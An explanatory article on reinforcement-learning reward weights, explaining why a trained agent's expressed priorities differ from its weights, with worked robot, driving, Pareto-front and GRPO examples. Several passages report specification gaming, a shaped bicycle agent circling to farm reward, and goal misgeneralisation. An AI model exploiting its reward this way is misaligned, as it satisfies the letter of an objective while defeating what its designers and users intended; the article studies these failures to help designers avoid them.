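# Reward weights and the priorities a trained agent expresses: why they differ and how to measure the difference

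## What reward weights are, and how an agent's priorities can differ from them

A reward weight is the number by which a designer multiplies one part of an agent's reward before adding the parts into a single score. Weights are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving scores for the results, because most useful tasks involve more than one aim. For example, a delivery robot should be quick but also careful, and a language model should answer correctly without rambling. An agent's priorities often don't match the relative sizes of its weights. If safety has weight 5 and energy use has weight 0.1, a perfectly trained robot can still take the riskier route to save energy, even though the weight on safety is fifty times larger.

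### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as where a robot stands and what is in its way. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number rating what happened. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. In a toy problem it can be a lookup table, but in most current systems it is a neural network.

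Training improves the policy by repeating a cycle, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) sets out in pseudocode. The algorithm runs the current policy, stores what happened, estimates how well the policy does, and adjusts it to do better. Nobody has to show the agent the right actions. The designer supplies the reward, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it, so what the agent learns depends heavily on how the designer constructed the reward.

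"A lot of it" means a lot over time. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the total reward from some moment onward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a sum in which later rewards shrink:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. Where the task has a fixed and known length, as Murphy points out, the designer can set γ to 1 and simply add the rewards up. (Discounting can also change which aims win out over which, a complication that can wait.)

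The return describes a whole stretch of behaviour. Choosing between two actions calls for something more local, the Q-value: the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. In symbols, close to those that MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

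R is the reward function and E is an average over chance, since the same action doesn't always have the same result. The Q-value of turning left at a junction depends on everything the policy will do after the turn, so the same turn can have a high Q-value under one policy and a low one under another. In practice, a Q-value is an estimate that a network learns from experience, so it can be wrong.

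### From several aims to one number

All of this assumes a single reward, which real tasks rarely have. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine obstacles to using these methods outside the laboratory, including learning from rewards that have several objectives or are poorly specified. In the paper's robot example, which is typical, the operators want good performance on the task, but also speed, energy efficiency and little wear on the machine.

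The standard answer is a weighted sum. The designer writes a separate reward term for each aim, multiplies each by a weight, and adds:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ

The formula is a simple weighted sum, but each term can be as complicated as the designer likes. R₁ might come from a crash detector and R₂ from a neural network that scores politeness. The same formula works for language models, where the model's answer replaces the robot's movements and the terms could be correctness and length. Because expectation is linear, the expected return is also a weighted sum of the expected returns on the separate terms, and Q-values can be split up in the same way.

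A reward weight has meaning only relative to the other weights. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every policy's return by ten, so the best policy stays the best. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe this geometrically by treating the weights as the coordinates of an arrow, where only the arrow's direction affects which policy is best.

Engineers mostly choose reward weights by trial and error. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe how this works for a water reservoir with a power plant. An engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for power output and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, trains the agent, and changes the numbers if its behaviour is unacceptable. They call this a "semi-blind manual process" and object that it leaves engineers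 guessing at trade-offs that the people responsible for the reservoir should decide. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers on self-driving cars how they had chosen their reward functions. All eight teams that explained their process had used trial and error.

Weights tuned this way may not reflect the designer's values. The designer kept them because they gave tolerable behaviour with a particular algorithm and amount of training, and may never have asked whether preventing a flood is worth the number of megawatt-hours the weights imply.

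### Intended priority, specified weight and expressed priority

People tend to conflate three things when they talk about what an agent "prioritises". The intended priority is how much the designer wants an aim to count against the others. It may exist only in words ("safety first") or as trades the designer would accept, such as thirty extra steps to avoid one near miss. The specified weight is the number in the code for that aim's reward term. The expressed priority is how much that term counts in the trained agent's choices, which someone has to measure. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

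A reward's weights can differ from what its designer intended before any training starts. Shi and Knox divide reward design into naming the objectives, finding measurable quantities to stand in for them, and fitting the weights, and each step can lose part of the designer's intention. No sensor measures passenger discomfort, for instance, so the designer has to use a proxy. Shi and Knox propose a more careful way to fit the weights than most designers use. A person chooses between pairs of hypothetical outcomes, and each choice rules out roughly half of the remaining weight combinations.

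Knox and colleagues tested nine published driving rewards for this problem. For each, they computed the undiscounted return of a trip that ends in a crash halfway and of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. All nine rewards tolerated crashes at least as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American teenager. These were research projects, one of them set in a racing video game, and nobody was about to use the results on public roads, but it is hard to believe that any of the designers intended this. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that exploits such a mismatch, satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student copying someone else's homework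 to get the marks.

The other gap is between the weights and the agent's behaviour. Even if the weights are exactly what the designer wanted, the trained agent may not trade the terms off accordingly, for example because training gets stuck. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a simulated two-legged robot learn early on to stand still, because it fell far more often than it walked and the penalty for falling outweighed everything else. When they raised the penalty's weight gradually from near zero to its normal value, the robot made more progress early in training than one that had the full weight throughout.

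An agent can also train well on a correct specification and still learn the wrong goal. Google DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers never intended.

The evidence from language models is cleaner. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight, expecting the model to give length less priority. On problems from AIME, a hard American competition, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points with either of the two training algorithms they used. That share rose clearly only when they cut the weight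 to 0.25.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a loading dock to a packing station, and its reward has three terms. The delivery term is 1 on arrival and has weight 10. The safety term is −1 for each near miss with a person and has weight 5. The energy term is −1 for each step and has weight 0.1. There is no discounting.

Two routes lead to the station. The short one takes 10 steps and crosses a busy aisle, with a 0.2 chance of one near miss. The long one takes 30 steps and carries no risk. Each entry below is a term's weight times its expected amount.

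| Term | Weight | Short route | Long route | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety | 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Energy | 0.1 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Total | | 8 | 7 | +1 |

The totals, 8 and 7, are the Q-values of the two choices at the dock. A well-trained robot takes the short route because the reward function gives it the higher total, so this choice is not a training error.

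The last column shows how much each term contributes to the choice of route, which is its weight times the difference between the two options. Energy has by far the smallest weight, but it contributes 2 points in favour of the short route because the routes differ by twenty steps (0.1 × 20). Safety contributes 1 point against the short route because the routes differ by only a fifth of a near miss (5 × 0.2). Delivery has the largest weight but contributes nothing because the parcel arrives either way, so the robot would take the same route even if the delivery weight were ten thousand. Ranking the terms by their effect on this choice therefore gives the reverse of their ranking by weight.

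Whether delivery is important to this robot depends on how importance is measured. Delivery ranks first by share of the total, because it supplies all of the positive points. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, compares two actions term by term. Doing that here gives the last column of the table and puts energy first. A third method is to delete a term and see whether the choice changes. Without energy, the totals become 9 and 10, and the robot switches to the long route. Without safety, or without delivery, it stays on the short one. By that test only energy matters, even though safety made a one-point difference in the term-by-term comparison.

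MacGlashan and colleagues based their measure, which they call influence, on this idea of removal. Their example is a term much like delivery here. It adds a large and nearly equal value to every action, so it has little influence on which one the agent picks.

The answer also depends on the situation. If the robot may stay at the dock for a total of 0, delivery matters a great deal, because without it both routes would total less than 0 and the robot would never set off. If instead the aisle is busier and the chance of a near miss is 0.5, the short route totals 6.5 and the robot takes the long one. Safety then determines the choice, although its weight is still 5. Trained agents vary in the same way. In one run of the walking robot, MacGlashan and colleagues found that forward progress outweighed avoiding a fall nearly all the way, except when the robot was about to drop into a pit and when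 an obstacle had stopped it. So a claim like "safety is this agent's second priority" is incomplete unless it specifies the situations and the method of measurement.

The robot example can also help explain the puzzle in the language-model results. When the robot's energy weight falls from 0.1 to 0.06, a cut of almost half, it still takes the short route, but at 0.04 it switches. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power output need not double the power, and Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy. Both effects occur here, even though the problem has only two options and no learning errors.

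If changing a reward's weight barely changes an agent's behavior, that alone is therefore only weak evidence that training ignored the weight. Liu and colleagues attribute the small change they saw to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards, and their training curves give this explanation some further support. The models reached nearly the full score for length early in training, while correctness dipped and recovered only later.

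Policies can also differ in ways that no reward term covers. Mone and colleagues built a game in which a submarine looks for treasure, and policies with similar returns on both treasure and time can send the submarine to opposite sides of the map. If one side is in another country's waters, that difference could matter more than anything in the reward, and comparing returns won't reveal it.

Someone who sets reward weights or judges the trained agent can start with the weights alone and work out which trades they imply, taking discounting into account, then look for a training method that preserves those trades. They can then learn a separate value for each reward term, infer the agent's priorities from those values, and check that inference against what the agent does. Only after these steps is it reasonable to decide how far to trust the designer's original objectives.

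## Working out what a set of weights asks for

A designer can misunderstand which behavior a set of weights favors, even if the learner estimates every return correctly and always finds the best policy for the reward as written. Most of the reasons are arithmetic, so the designer can find them on paper before training.

### Weights as exchange rates

Every policy has a value vector, V = (V₁, V₂, …, Vₘ), which lists the return to expect from that policy on each reward term separately. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show how this list relates to the return on the combined reward:

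E[ Σ γᵗ(w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ) ] = w₁V₁ + … + wₘVₘ

Because expectation is linear, a policy's expected return is the weighted sum of the entries in its value vector. A perfect learner therefore picks the available policy with the highest weighted sum, and the weights affect its behaviour only through this sum.

Suppose a change of policy loses one unit of return on the first term. The total stays the same if the change also gains w₁/w₂ units on the second term, and rises if it gains more. So the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between units of return. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mine that yields several minerals, where the value vector holds the expected kilos of each and the weights are the prices per kilo. A kilo of gold costs far more than a kilo of iron, but a mining company can still earn most of its money from iron. Similarly, the warehouse robot's weights of 5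 for safety and 0.1 for energy mean only that one near miss lowers the total as much as fifty steps do, so they shouldn't be read as "98% safety".

Reading weights as prices also gives a way to test them. Knox and colleagues take three outcomes, a bad one, a safe default and a good one, and look for the probability *p* at which a gamble between the good and the bad outcome is worth exactly as much as the default:

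G(default) = p · G(good) + (1 − p) · G(bad)

Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 95 for a crash, and trips are 10 km long. The undiscounted return G is 0 for staying parked, 10 for a completed trip, and 5 − 95 = −90 for a crash halfway. Driving and parking tie when the probability p of completing a trip is 0.9, so this reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. At the tie, the car covers nine full trips and one half trip per crash, or 95 km, which equals the penalty. At one point per kilometre, the crash penalty always equals the number of kilometres per crash at which driving and parking tie. A designer who wants at least 100,000 km between crashes therefore has to set the penalty at 100,000, which few people would choose by instinct. Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested would favour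 driving over parking at 2,000 times the crash rate they used for a drunk teenager.

### What changes the rate by accident

The units of a term are the easiest thing to get wrong. Switching from kilometres to metres without changing the weight makes distance count a thousand times as much in the return. Some terms have no single natural unit. When Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for obeying traffic law, the penalties came as fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly time in prison. They suggest expressing everything in money, which would make weights unnecessary. This is plausible because governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Someone still has to do the conversion, but that figure has at least been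 debated in public.

A reward term measured in a sensible unit can still mislead, because a weighted sum treats equal amounts of it as equally good. Knox and colleagues consider a term for progress, measured as the share of the route covered. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but people would not consider them equally good.

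How often a term pays out matters as much as its unit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step adds up to

0.1 + 0.099 + 0.09801 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

so over a long task it weighs as much as a single immediate reward of 10. The designer may have thought of the first number as tiny and the second as large. If someone changes the discount factor to 0.9, the stream of penalties is worth only 1, and at 0.999 it is worth 100. The weights in the code are identical in all three cases.

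In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions* (Kusari and How, 2019), an agent moves around a grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, and receives a fixed "living reward" at each non-exit square. Changing the living reward from 0 to −0.5 produces a clearly different best policy, even though −0.5 is smaller in magnitude than either exit reward.

The length of a step has a similar effect. In an undiscounted task, a robot that makes twenty decisions a second incurs a per-step penalty twice as often on the same trip as one that makes ten. So nobody can work out a reward's exchange rates without knowing the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one reported all of this along with its reward function. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers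 for the details missing from the other nine.

Discounting also makes late consequences count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 is worth about 5 if it arrives after 69 steps and about 1 after 230. Suppose a robot can save 0.1 points of energy per step for ten steps by running a bearing too hot, but this causes a breakdown 500 steps later, or fifty seconds if the robot takes ten steps a second. The designer has set the penalty for a breakdown at 100, a thousand times the energy penalty. After discounting, the breakdown penalty is 0.66 and the energy saving is 0.96, so the best policy ruins the bearing.

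Many designers who discount rewards don't mean to express a preference for earlier ones. Knox and colleagues treat the driving task as undiscounted, the usual choice for trips that end, and note that nearly all the papers discounted anyway because it helps deep networks learn. The exchange rates between outcomes in training then differ from those in the task as the designer intended it.

Finally, terms can overlap by accident. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 5 and a dent adds 3 for repairs. Hitting a wall then carries a penalty of 8, while hitting a pedestrian without damaging the car carries only 5, even though neither weight is absurd by itself. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and damage to the car, and counting damage to the car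 only once, though they admit that these are not always easy to separate. Leaving a concern out altogether gives it a weight of zero. A reward with no term for passengers' comfort, for example, allows any amount of hard braking to save a second.

### Weights that do nothing

A weight has no effect on the best policy, whatever its size, if no available action can change the return from its term. Delivery is an example, because its return is the same on both of the warehouse robot's routes. Increasing a penalty can also have no further effect once it is big enough to make the agent avoid it. When Kusari and How made the bad exit in their grid five times worse, from −1 to −5, the values of the other squares did not change.

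A constant reward can still produce different returns, though. The living reward in that grid is the same on every ordinary square, but it changes the best policy because the agent's route determines how many times the agent collects it. Similarly, a fixed bonus for each step doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length, but it gives the agent a reason to delay the end of an episode if the agent can control when that happens.

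A less obvious group of idle weights comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards behaviour whose benefit comes only later. Shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016) gives a toy example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a line of four positions, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for the last step to the goal. The designer then adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle can gain 1 per round trip by rocking back and forth forever, and it has no incentive to reach the goal. Klassen also describes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point.

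Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which shaping rewards avoid this. The designer first assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, starting from s₀, the extra rewards add up to

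[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The same thing happens at every later step, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can change it. Multiplying the shaping term by a weight of 50 turns it into −50Φ(s₀), which no policy can change either.

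In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line still give 3 extra points for a step forward, but they take 3 away for a step back. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to rewards with several terms.

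The guarantee depends on how a run ends. Without discounting, the leftover is Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is harmless if all runs finish in the same final state. If a time limit can stop the agent anywhere, the leftover rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

A potential-based term may still be useful. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that adding such a term to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a value estimate for each state and action, has the same effect as starting with different estimates. The term's weight can therefore speed up or slow down learning without changing the best policy.

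Someone reading a list of weights therefore has to know what form each term takes. For example, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two ways of rewarding a walking robot for tracking a target speed, which can look almost alike in code. Direct shaping rewards the robot for how well it is tracking at each moment, so the weight sets how much tracking counts against the other terms. The potential-based version rewards only improvement in tracking, and its weight does not set that trade-off.

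Adding shaping directly to the reward seems to be the norm in driving research. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 publications, and none of the eight they examined closely separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. One reward penalised changing lanes, which is a reasonable hint for a beginner but also discourages changing lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

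### Compromises that no weights reach

Sometimes no choice of weights will select the policy the designer wants. Suppose an agent has three policies available, with value vectors (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and the designer wants the balanced one. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1 and *p* is the first weight, the three policies score 10*p*, 4 and 10(1 − *p*). Whatever *p* is, either 10*p* or 10(1 − *p*) is at least 5, so the balanced policy never scores highest.

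The same thing happens in a less artificial setting. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has time for three moves before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each, because driving between them uses up a move. The vectors are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and no weights select the option of serving both. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with their mining example. An owner may prefer a site with some of both minerals, to keep two clients happy, even though no pair of prices would make that site the most profitable.

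Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its returns on the first and second terms. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the total means sliding this line outward until it touches the last point. The segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies below it, and the sliding line always reaches one of the segment's ends after it has passed (4, 4). All three policies are on the Pareto front because none beats another on both terms. But no choice of weights can pick out a policy where the front dents inward, as it does at (4, 4).

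The problem also arises in optimisation outside reinforcement learning. Minimising weighted sums was already a standard way to map the possible compromises between several criteria when Das and Dennis (1997) examined its drawbacks in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) applied the criticism to learning agents in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They built three test problems with known Pareto fronts, so that anyone could see which policies a method missed, and argued that systems should produce a set of solutions instead of one.

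If the balanced policy improves to (6, 6), it lies outside the segment and weights can reach it, though only some weights:

| Share of weight on first term | Score of (10, 0) | Score of (6, 6) | Score of (0, 10) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 6 | 7.0 | (0, 10) |
| 0.39 | 3.9 | 6 | 6.1 | (0, 10) |
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 6 | 5.9 | (6, 6) |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | 6 | 4.1 | (6, 6) |
| 0.61 | 6.1 | 6 | 3.9 | (10, 0) |

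Between 0.4 and 0.6 the weights make no difference. Just below 0.4, a nudge of 0.02 takes the first return from 0 to 6.

Some of the literature describes this relationship as smooth, which is true only of the total score. Kusari and How argue that the optimal value changes smoothly with the weights, and conclude that the policy does too. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is convex and piecewise linear in the weights, meaning that its graph is made of straight segments joined at kinks. In the table, the best score falls steadily to 6 as the share rises to 0.4, stays at 6 until 0.6 and then climbs again. The policy changes abruptly at each kink, even though the score never jumps.

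The size of the jumps depends on the problem. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, studied finite problems where the objectives are long-run average costs. They proved that the achievable value vectors form a solid with flat faces, that each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, and that neighbouring corners belong to policies that differ in exactly one state. Changing the policy in one state often has a small effect, but the effect can be large if the agent chooses between two routes in that state.

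Allowing random policies partly solves this problem. An agent that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the first and third policies averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both terms. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that once random policies are allowed, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weights. But a policy can be optimal for some weights without being the only optimal one. At *p* = 0.5 the coin-tossing policy scores 5, and so do both policies it mixes, so a perfect learner has no reason to prefer the mixture. At any other *p*, the learner prefers one of those two policies. People may also not want a random policy. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that nobody should consider a dam policy with some chance of flooding a town, however good its averages.

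### Choosing by outcome

Hayes and colleagues suggest postponing the decision until the engineer has computed a set of policies, each best under some plausible preference. The people responsible then compare the policies' value vectors and pick one, so the engineer doesn't have to guess weights. Roijers and colleagues explain that people often find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. A water board that can't put a price on a flood can probably still say which of six dam policies it prefers, given each one's expected floods, power and irrigation.

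There is some evidence that this finds better policies. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which a controller has to engage quickly but smoothly. The first study used a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second trained policies under several ways of combining speed and smoothness, and some of those policies were better than any from the first.

Looking at outcomes can also show that the list of reward terms is wrong. Hayes and colleagues describe a scenario in which a city trains a traffic controller with pollution as a single term, and only a map of the results reveals that the pollution is concentrated around a school. The designer can then add a separate term for sensitive places, a need that adjusting the original weights would not have revealed.

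The obvious way to build the set is to train one policy for each of many weight vectors, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of reward terms. Dividing the total weight into steps of 0.1 gives 11 combinations for two terms, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Many of those runs are redundant because whole ranges of weights lead to the same policy, as the table shows. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that in small simulated worlds, many distinct weight settings converged on solutions the search had already found. In one of those worlds, a method that learned the whole set in a single run found nearly all of the Pareto front. Felten and colleagues point out that policies for neighbouring weights tend to resemble each other, so reusing what is learned in one training run can reduce the computation needed for another.

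A large set is also hard to choose from. People can read the value vectors of a handful of policies side by side, but with hundreds they need help, for example from a program that presents pairs for them to compare and uses the answers to model their preferences. And if the engineer produced the set by varying linear weights, it contains no policy like (4, 4), so the water board won't learn from it that such a compromise exists.

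### Constraints, thresholds and non-linear utility

The other response is to give up the weighted sum. One option is to maximise one term subject to a constraint that another meets a minimum. If the second return must be at least 4, the agent with policies (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) can't use (10, 0), so it chooses (4, 4), which has a higher first return than (0, 10). If it may randomise, it can do better by following (10, 0) six days in ten and (0, 10) on the other four, for an average of (6, 4).

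A constraint suits aims for which the designer can name an acceptable level, such as a legal limit on emissions. But as Roijers and colleagues note, any policy that misses a constraint ranks below every policy that meets it, whatever else it achieves. If the constraint requires a return of at least 4 on the second term, a policy that returns 3.99 is unacceptable however well it does on the first, and raising the return from 4 to 10 adds no value.

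Thresholds apply the same idea to each choice of action. The agent discards actions whose expected return on the first term is too low, then takes the remaining action that does best on the second. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works through a case in which one action fails the threshold, two pass, and the agent takes the faster of the two. Such rules have their own problems when the environment is random.

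A more general option is a non-linear utility, a function that turns the value vector into a score without simply adding up its parts. Taking the smaller of the two returns gives the three policies scores of 0, 4 and 0, and multiplying the returns gives 0, 16 and 0, so the balanced policy scores highest either way. Some aims need this kind of function because they require several conditions to be met together. Knox and colleagues mention a trip that counts as a success only if the car arrives and hits nothing.

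With a non-linear utility, the designer also has to decide whether to score the average run or each run separately. This choice makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it does for the smaller-of-two utility. The coin-tossing agent averages (5, 5), so its average scores 5, but one return is 0 every day, so its daily score is always 0. The agent is therefore better than the balanced policy if the designer scores the average, and much worse if the designer scores each day. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and only needs to be on time on average, while the other pays a fine for each late arrival and needs a policy that works every day.

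A non-linear utility also makes training harder. Standard algorithms rely on being able to add the reward so far to the best achievable future reward, which fails here because the best future choice depends on what the agent has already collected. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the utility is the product of the two returns, and the agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has collected nothing so far, (1, 1) is better, since its product is 1 and the other's is 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better.

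Attempts to use non-linear objectives in practice have had mixed results. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, a non-linear rule did better than linear weights in one experiment and worse in another. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried to build non-linear objectives into PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and found no setting that was stable across environments. A mild non-linearity made no useful difference, and a strong one disrupted training.

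Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out a further drawback that earlier work had missed. If the right action depends on the reward received so far, the agent has to keep receiving rewards after training ends to choose correctly. An agent trained on a weighted sum doesn't need rewards once it has stopped learning.

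In their example, the first move yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the agent then chooses which of the two to add, and the utility is the smaller of the two resulting totals. An agent that knows what it received picks the other one and scores 4 every time, while an agent that doesn't know picks wrong half the time and averages 2. Supplying the reward to the agent is trivial in a video game, but a robot whose training rewards came from motion-capture equipment and thermal cameras may need that equipment installed wherever it works.

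Vamplew and Foale propose training a second model to predict the rewards, but it has to be in place from the start of training. In the example, a reward model would predict the average of the two outcomes, (2, 2), so the agent couldn't tell which one occurred. They then add a safe route that always yields (3, 3). An agent that sees its true rewards should ignore this route, since it can score 4 without taking it, but an agent that will have only predictions should take the route and score 3. An engineer who trains with true rewards and swaps in predictions at deployment therefore gets the wrong policy.

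The requirement does not apply in some cases, such as when the environment is fully predictable or when rewards arrive only at the end. The second case includes a language model that receives scores for correctness and length only after it completes an answer. A designer who wants to judge each answer separately can multiply the two scores, or take the smaller, and train on the result as an ordinary single reward.

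## Training so that the weights keep their meaning

Even when a designer chooses the right weights, training can change how strongly each reward term influences the policy. This can happen because learning algorithms rarely use the weighted reward directly. They first convert it into a training signal, usually by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. Most recent work on this problem concerns language models, and most of it starts from a single algorithm.

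### Scoring answers against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model by comparing its own answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16. A program scores each answer on every reward term and adds the weighted scores into a total. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its total lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

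Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r)) / std(r), with rⱼ = w₁r₁ⱼ + … + wₘrₘⱼ

Here rⱼ is the total for answer j, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, the older standard, needs a second network to predict how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

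GRPO divides all the terms in a group by the same standard deviation, so it preserves their relative weights when it compares two answers to the same prompt, but not across prompts. Suppose all sixteen answers to an easy question are correct and half of them exceed a length limit. With a length weight of 1, the answers within the limit total 2 and the others total 1. With a length weight of 0.25, the totals are 1.25 and 1. Both the gap and the standard deviation shrink to a quarter of their former size, so the advantages are about +1 and −1 in both cases. The weight cancels out this way in every group where only one term varies, which could be most groups if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on the other term.

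Some versions of the algorithm, including Dr. GRPO, skip the division. This keeps the exchange rates the same for every prompt, but it has its own drawbacks.

### The term with the largest spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, asked how closely each reward term tracks the advantage that GRPO computes from the sum. Their Theorem 1 gives the answer for a large group and unweighted terms:

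Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

In this formula, σᵢ is the standard deviation of term i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the covariances of term i with all the other terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and term i's correlation with the total is σᵢ/σ, so it grows with σᵢ.

Their toy example has two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the terms are uncorrelated, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.1. The first term's correlation with the advantage is then 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20 and the second's is 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98, so the second term decides nearly everything. Adding weights means replacing each σᵢ with wᵢσᵢ:

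| Weights (first, second) | First term's correlation | Second term's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2, 1 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 5, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10, 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

A designer who considers the first term twice as important as the second and sets their weights to 2 and 1 still gets a training signal that mostly follows the second term.

Whether this is a fault depends on where the spread comes from. In the warehouse, the delivery term has no spread and rightly has no influence. If the agent can gain five times as much from one term as from another, a designer who thinks of weights as exchange rates should want that term to dominate. This is a problem when the spread comes from arbitrary units or from noise.

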